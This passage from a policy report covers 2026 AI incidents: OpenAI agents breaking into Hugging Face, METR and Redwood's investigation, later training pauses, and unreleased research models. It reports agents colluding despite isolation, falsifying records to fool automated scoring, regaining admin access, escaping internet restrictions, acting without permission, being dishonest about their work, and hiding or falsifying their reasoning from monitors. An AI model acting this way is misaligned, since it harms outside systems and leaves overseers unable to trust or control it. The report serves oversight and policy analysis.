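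On August 24, OpenAI said it would share the finished report with "relevant government authorities" (quoted in KQ2, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The report was public two days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California's reporting law arguably did not apply, because the break-in caused no physical injury and did not clearly meet the law's test for deceptive models.

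Other officials had to ask for information. On July 31 the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat requested a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites only OpenAI's public post and news articles, so the two members apparently still had only public information ten days after the disclosure.

State attorneys general had stronger tools. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on August 4, Alabama and 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. On August 24, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI's safety protocols and its records of how the models behaved. The subpoena could legally compel OpenAI to hand over documents about Internal Model 1 that it would not volunteer. But Alabama could issue it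 only because the break-in had already made the model's existence public.

### From "pre-release model" to research prototype

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The public thus learned that the company had a model stronger than any it sold, but "pre-release" suggested that customers would soon get it. A week later, OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

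The July 21 statement gave only a basic outline of the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI had not said what data the models reached or how long they had access. Three days later, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, noted that OpenAI also had not explained how the two models worked together or which internal controls had failed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted to know more about how AI companies use their models internally, "not just testing before they release products".

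OpenAI also compared poorly with Hugging Face, which published a long technical account on July 29. OpenAI's latest update, from the day before, was seven bullet points. Fortune put the contrast in its headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said more on August 5, when two employees told a security conference that the problems went back to May.

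The 37-page August report filled many of the gaps. It covers what OpenAI had trained the model to do, how few people used it, the missed warnings and the dates the company shut it down. It also describes a second research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. On July 19, agents running on that model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but had different post-training.

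OpenAI still did not publish Internal Model 1's parameter count, training compute or general test scores. So outsiders cannot tell whether it crossed a compute threshold, or how much more capable it was than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's report is less technical than Hugging Face's account, which shows code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's report also omits the instructions it gave the agents, which would show whether OpenAI had in some way encouraged the attack. An outside investigation published the same day partly answered that question. It found that the instructions limited agents to one specific weakness in each test exercise and said that any other approach would fail.

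### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to study how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. They agreed on the terms with OpenAI on July 29 and spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

The investigation's mandate was narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period under study, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into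 OpenAI's own systems. The mandate also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response.

The investigators received about 1,300 unredacted records of individual agents' work, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run Internal Model 1 or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

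They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated despite being meant to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on Internal Model 1 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received impossible test exercises, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. A few agents refused to join the attack. Others often recognized that it was wrong and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

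The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. METR found that they could already produce answers that would pass as correct, and mainly attacked to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the records. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring system, not people. The findings still corrected the early impression of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, who as of July 22 had seen no sign of scheming or of attempts to mislead users (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*).

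These findings are weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the analysis. There was far too much material for three people to read. METR caught several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents intended, which depended more on the model's judgment.

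OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used Internal Model 1, which a regulator interested in secret models would most want to know. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

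### Credit and criticism

OpenAI went public a day after it linked its models to the break-in, although it had no clear legal duty to do so. It volunteered that one of the models was unreleased and more capable than its products, when it could have described the attacker only as "OpenAI models". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that the two companies had worked closely together and that he saw no malicious intent. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit by METR's investigators, but when they noted gaps in their data, it invited them back twice and gave them more. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

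The criticism is equally well founded. OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it understood what had happened, but it took too long to work that out. It then left a misleading description of the model uncorrected for a week and didn't give a full account for five weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the METR report objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

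Arnold and Llerena point to a problem with judging OpenAI too harshly. While reporting is voluntary, a company that offers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI received a subpoena because it was open about Internal Model 1, whereas an attorney general has nothing to ask a company that never mentions its research models. This is also a reason to make reporting compulsory, because quieter companies would then face the same questions.

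### A model in quarantine

OpenAI shut Internal Model 1 down in stages. By July 23 it had locked the weights of the model's whole family, and staff reported that all work with those models had stopped. On July 25 it ended all training and use of Internal Model 1 and models derived from it. It encrypted the saved copies, moved them to restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them. It also paused some training of other models.

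OpenAI said publicly on July 28 that it had deactivated the model, but the next day it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. The July 28 statement may have been accurate for Internal Model 1 itself. Still, OpenAI needed almost a week after locking the weights to find every version in use, even though it had far better access than any regulator would have.

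The quarantine means ordinary researchers at OpenAI can no longer use the model, and METR's investigators could not use it either. But no outsider has confirmed where all the copies are. OpenAI has not said that it deleted the weights or that it will never use them again, and its report sets conditions for bringing models back into use. Keeping the weights would let investigators run the model later to find out why it behaved as it did, though the weights could still be stolen.

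Locking the weights also does not affect what the model produced beforehand. Internal Model 1 may have generated training data for other models, as Meta's Behemoth did for Maverick. METR's mandate did not cover whether the model had contributed to OpenAI's products in this way, and OpenAI did not address the question in its report.

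## OpenAI's Astra: paused training and a delayed release

On August 18, 2026, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it had slowed the training of its newest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It cited the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's own safety rules.

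The two-week pause was already over when ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) presented it as something OpenAI was about to do. Only the largest run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI did not give the exact dates of the pause. Smaller training runs, other research and product work had continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

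### What the "Critical" level requires

The rules are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy from December 2023 that ties the company's precautions to what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only the "High" level for hacking. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help;
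- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The policy requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so it applies even to a model that is never released.

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it was sure that Astra had these abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model used flaws it had discovered itself to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also scored 100% on a test of writing exploits. OpenAI worried that the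 test material had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test as well, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, 25 days after its first warning. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs.

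Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, however, that in simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on. The two results may both be right. OpenAI had modeled its test on an incident it had just spent weeks studying, so Astra's perfect score is weaker evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

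### The September pause

On September 20, a research model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The public learned of this on September 25. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

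The incident was an early test of safeguards OpenAI had announced in August, which required staff to stop an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September, the monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. An automatic stop had failed, and staff were unsure whether to end the run themselves. It is unclear whether the alert had top priority. OpenAI also found earlier cases of agents reaching outside services by the same route, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them.

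OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, using software flaws nobody had known about, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, outsiders had no way of knowing the pause was over. The length of the pause is uncertain. OpenAI's figure of 11 days, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, counts from September 20, when only the affected run had stopped. The wider pause lasted six days if it began on the day OpenAI announced it.

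### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks than earlier models, but was more likely to continue without the user's permission and to use outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Astra was a different model from the one added to the chatbot on September 20.

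Associated Press (2026) described the release as delayed, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* followed the Journal in calling it cancelled. The difference is partly one of naming, because OpenAI dropped this version but planned to keep its base model, the result of the first and largest stage of training, for later versions of GPT-6. Customers may therefore use much of GPT-6.1 Astra under a different version number.

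A named executive gave a safety reason on the record for Astra, which did not happen with Arrakis, Claude 3.5 Opus or Llama 4 Behemoth. The timing was convenient for OpenAI because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, but the company had little to gain from inventing a story about its own model deceiving people.

### Which runs resumed

Astra is a line of OpenAI models. The one in development in August went on sale in early September as GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month. OpenAI then dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

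| Work | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | Resumed by August 18 |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on August 18 | Under way from August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | On hold on September 1 | Unknown |
| Research model that reached the chatbot | Stopped on September 20 | Abandoned, with a new run planned |
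| Other training and internal use of the most capable models | Paused in late September | Resumed on October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release dropped by September 28 | Base model kept for later versions |

The largest run is the hardest to follow. In August OpenAI called it "planned", which suggests that it had not begun. On September 1 the company wrote that it had "restarted" a large run it had paused. This is probably the same run, but it is unclear whether it continued from a saved copy or started from the beginning. OpenAI linked its larger runs to future versions of Astra without specifying which ones. The September pause presumably interrupted this run again, unless this was the run that OpenAI abandoned. The replacement for the abandoned model may start from the same base model, in which case OpenAI would be repeating only the reinforcement learning.

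### Who knew, and who could check

Most of what the public knows about the pauses comes from OpenAI's own posts. Reporters learned more about the releases. The Journal broke the news of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI gave its August 7 warning to Axios first. In the Axios story, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. It is unclear whether officials heard before the press did.

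OpenAI also promised to let government agencies test Astra's abilities, but such tests can't show whether the company has stopped training its next model. There is no public sign that any authority checked either pause.

Checking the pause from outside would be difficult, because a developer can move chips from a paused run to other work and the data center may use as much power as before. An inspector would need records from inside the company, such as the list of jobs on each group of chips and the dates of a model's saved copies. A gap in those dates would be good evidence that a particular run had stopped. It would not rule out a second run that the company had left off the list, although the owner of a rented data center could confirm how many chips were busy. The inspector would also need a precise claim to check. OpenAI paused "certain" training in the summer and work on its "most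 capable models" in September, but it never published a list of the runs.

OpenAI has let outsiders look at some of its internal systems. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, the groups that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, published a pilot review describing several new weaknesses they had found. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also called for California to amend its frontier AI law, SB 53, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

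### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that would apply to every developer. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests basing them on how well a base model predicts text it has not seen before. The measure is called log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave the token that came next. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. The scores are easier to understand when converted to the typical probability that a model gives the correct token. That probability is e raised to minus the score if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

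| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are thinking. He also wants shared rules for testing such models by the time anyone first uses them, including inside the company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

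The essay was an unusual disclosure. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, developers normally keep perplexity figures secret, and OpenAI's graph included an internal model that scored better than GPT-6.2. Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better training methods as well as more computation. An inspector with brief access to a base model could measure its perplexity directly, provided the developer had not trained the model on the test text.

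Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished code and developers divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test text and used the same tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from the company's method of measurement.

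Like a compute threshold, the score can fail to reflect improvements made after the base model is finished, a weakness that Pachocki acknowledges. Thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The August pause was about reinforcement learning, one of those stages, so a limit on perplexity would not have required the pause.

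### Relying on voluntary pauses

OpenAI stopped work without waiting for a law or a court order. It also added monitoring that, by its estimate, used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The September pause gave it time to find and fix ways agents could escape. Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

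The pause cost OpenAI less commercially than it might sound, since GPT-6 Astra still went on sale about a month after the company's first warning. OpenAI also controls the policy that led it to slow down, the Preparedness Framework. It was already rewriting the framework during the August restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, because the break-in had exposed dangers in training that the old version did not handle well. But OpenAI could also loosen its rules. In February, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause, arguing that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals kept advancing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

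Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August either. It said that its most capable models did not need a pause if the safeguards in its latest risk report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, so they had more to lose by falling behind. Anthropic later joined the calls for a slowdown, but according to thezvi, it wrote in its stock market filing that its appeal "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

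Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to intervene. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Altman to support the request. Such an order would let someone other than OpenAI decide when training could resume.

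## Research models known mainly by their results

In the fall of 2026, while OpenAI was pausing and restarting its training runs, it published hundreds of mathematical results from a model that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic did something similar with unreleased versions of Claude. Mathematics suits this kind of announcement because readers can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. Computers increasingly do the checking, using Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A developer can therefore show convincingly what a model can do while disclosing almost nothing else about it.

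Outsiders can check a proof, unlike the test scores Meta published for Behemoth. But a proof is evidence of only one success, and readers can't tell from it how often the model fails, what else it can do or how it behaves when nobody is watching.

### OpenAI's olympiad model, July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. The model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without outside help or software tools, and former medalists graded its answers anonymously. About one in ten of that year's human contestants won gold.

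OpenAI put the full solutions online but did not publish the model's size, any safety tests or the number of employees using it. Sam Altman and Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, did not expect to release anything this good at mathematics for several months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched a few weeks later, was a different model. It is not clear which of the many models OpenAI has released since, if any, were developed from the experimental one.

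### The unit distance model, May 2026

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture made by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface grew only barely faster than n. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. However small δ is, this eventually outgrows what Erdős expected. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

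OpenAI published the proof, a shortened version of the model's reasoning, and data on how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI described the model only as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. It said the same abilities would be useful in biology, engineering and AI research. A regulator would want to know how the model performed on dangerous tasks in those fields, but OpenAI reported no safety tests and gave no name, size or release plan. GPT-5.6 went to its first outside partners 37 days later, but the announcement does not show whether it was the same model.

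### The model behind the October 2026 results

OpenAI was more open about when it trained its next mathematical model. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), training began on August 28, and the model was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which OpenAI was only then putting on sale. On September 1, OpenAI assigned the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, to groups of AI agents running on the new model. By September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents had solved one of them by proving that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit in a finite time. Willison calculated that the agents' output on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

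The model therefore solved a famous problem about a week into training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. If a law had required a report only on the finished model, the report would have come after the model's best-known achievement. Training may have begun before August 28, however, if OpenAI was counting from the latest stage, which would have built on an existing base model.

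OpenAI wrote that it had monitored and isolated the agents throughout, but published no safety results. Readers had reason to want them, because agents running mostly on Internal Model 1 had broken out of an OpenAI test environment less than two months earlier.

Keeping the model private also made a dispute over credit harder to settle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a closely related problem. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen their unpublished work. It could not rule out that anonymized data from Buckmaster's and Alpöge's use of OpenAI products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. OpenAI offered to show them its prompts, but these would not reveal what was in the training data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised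 a wider concern about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That is roughly one family for every 11 problems, although a family can contain several results. Publishing the number of attempts was useful because a list of successes alone would have hidden the failures.

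OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also gives the average computing power used per result, equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This figure covers only running the model and cannot be used to work out how much computation went into training, which is what legal thresholds are based on.

An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI disclosed computing figures and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the model's name, its size or who inside the company could use it. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. Mills (2026) still described it as unreleased on November 24 in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees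 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have drawn on some of the same work.

### The research versions of Claude

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. It holds that all the important zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a single line. In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove it. The model failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the important zeros lie on the line, up from a previous minimum of 41.6%.

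Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the work well, including Sumner's role, the roughly 60 helper agents and the 31 million tokens of output. It leaves out the model's name, size and safety tests, and the number of employees with access. Sumner's involvement suggests that access was not limited to Anthropic's mathematicians.

On November 20, Alpöge, who had helped check the August result, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof, posted on his personal website, is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

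The public learned less about this model than about any of the others. Alpöge did not specify the version of Claude in his announcement, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Later reports described it only as an internal or research version. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. Alpöge had asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce the proof, and wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic's shares began trading that week, so the constraint may have been legal limits on company announcements around a stock market listing, but that is a guess.

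In August Anthropic had written that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. What happened three months later might be due to a much stronger model, a more expert user, or both. The August user mostly sent Claude encouragement, while Alpöge, a number theorist, steered it toward a promising approach. Since Anthropic identified neither version, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the user. It is also not publicly known whether either version became a product.

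### How many months separate internal and public models

Delaney and Acharya (2025) used the olympiad model as an example of a wider pattern in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Like Stix and colleagues, they expected companies to hold back models that automate research, which could widen the gap between internal and public models. Outsiders rarely learn how many internal models a company has, but in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

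At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, which Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, called the company's next major model. Customers could buy GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

| Model | First dated sign of the model | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
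| OpenAI's olympiad model | Result announced in July 2025 | Not expected for "several months" | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use from February 24, 2026 | Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, on June 9 | 3.5 months |
| Astra | Results published at the start of August 2026 | Early September | At least 1 month |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | In training from August 28, 2026 | Still unreleased on November 24 | At least 12 weeks |
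| Claude version used for the Riemann proof | Work began on October 6, 2026 | Still unreleased on November 24 | At least 7 weeks |

The October 6 date comes from a timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled, described in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026). The date rests on the assumption that he used the same version throughout.

In 2026, the public seems to have been roughly one to four months behind the companies' own staff. The lag was longer for GPT-4. Measured in months, the lag shows no sign yet of the widening that Delaney and Acharya expected, though six cases are too few to establish a trend.

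The estimate is probably too low. For several models, the first date is when someone published or began work on a result, and employees may have been using the model well before that. The last two gaps in the table were still growing. The estimate also leaves out models that nobody outside the companies has heard of, and companies could be keeping those longest. A public version may also be weaker than the internal one. Fable 5, for example, passed many biology questions to an older model, so its release did not close the gap in biology.

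Spectacular results can also make the gap between research models and public ones look larger than it is. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents and a budget that few customers could match. Public models have produced major results too. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge disproved another old conjecture in July 2026 using Claude Fable 5, which was on sale. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) notes Meta's report that mathematicians solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window. Research models are also not always ahead of public ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the internal model used for that project as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". OpenAI's October results are better evidence of a real gap because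 most of them needed only one agent and a few hours.

The length of a delay also doesn't measure the difference in ability between unreleased and public models. If models improve faster than they used to, a three-month delay in 2026 could mean a bigger difference than a seven-month delay did in 2022.

### What employees told Axios

Mills spoke with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

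The sources gave two technical reasons. First, during reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or falsify it to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully," one researcher said of models smarter than people.

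Mills doesn't name these sources, which is understandable if employees are unsure how far the law protects them. The article doesn't identify the models or give test results, and it is unclear how many sources held each opinion. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company denied the central claim in its reply, and OpenAI had already decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less honest about what it had done.

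### Keep them internal, stop training, or fix and release

One group wants companies to reserve their strongest models for internal use. Outsiders would still benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. OpenAI's October release worked roughly this way, since mathematicians received the proofs and OpenAI kept the model. The approach makes most sense if the main danger is misuse by customers. Delaney and Acharya suggested using the time before release to prepare society, for example by letting security companies find and fix software flaws first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later did this with Mythos Preview.

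"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Internal Model 1 strongly supports this, since OpenAI never intended to sell it and it still carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It did not say which model or how long the delay lasted.

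Others want companies to stop training new models. If a developer can't control a model on its own computers, withholding it from customers won't solve the problem. But a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful competitors, so Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits for the whole industry. Altman called that proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

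The remaining group thinks researchers can fix the problems and then release the models. This view is closest to what OpenAI says it is doing with its mathematical model, and a spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. But it is hard to know when a fix has worked, because a good test result is less reassuring if a model can recognize a test and invent an innocent explanation for its actions.

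*Beware delaying public deployment*, published in mid-2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that delay has its own dangers. If a company uses an internal model to do most of its AI research, that model helps build its successor and may pass on its own goals, including harmful ones. A company that tests only the successor, and only before selling it, tests too late to prevent this. While release is delayed, the public and most officials see only older models and don't realize how fast AI is advancing. A few people also have sole control of the most powerful systems, which outside researchers can't study.

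The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It even suggests that the company release a model capable of automating AI research to the public before using it for that purpose. Giving access to only a few partners would lose most of the benefit, because society as a whole would not see what the model can do.

The author is tentative, and concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Release could also help competitors build their own models faster, which the author considers perhaps the strongest objection. The argument is least convincing on Mythos Preview, which the author would have released soon after training. When Anthropic announced that model in April, software makers had barely begun to fix the flaws it had found,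 and an immediate release would have given attackers the same tool as the people trying to fix the flaws.

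## US federal rules: from mandatory reports to an unpublished voluntary framework

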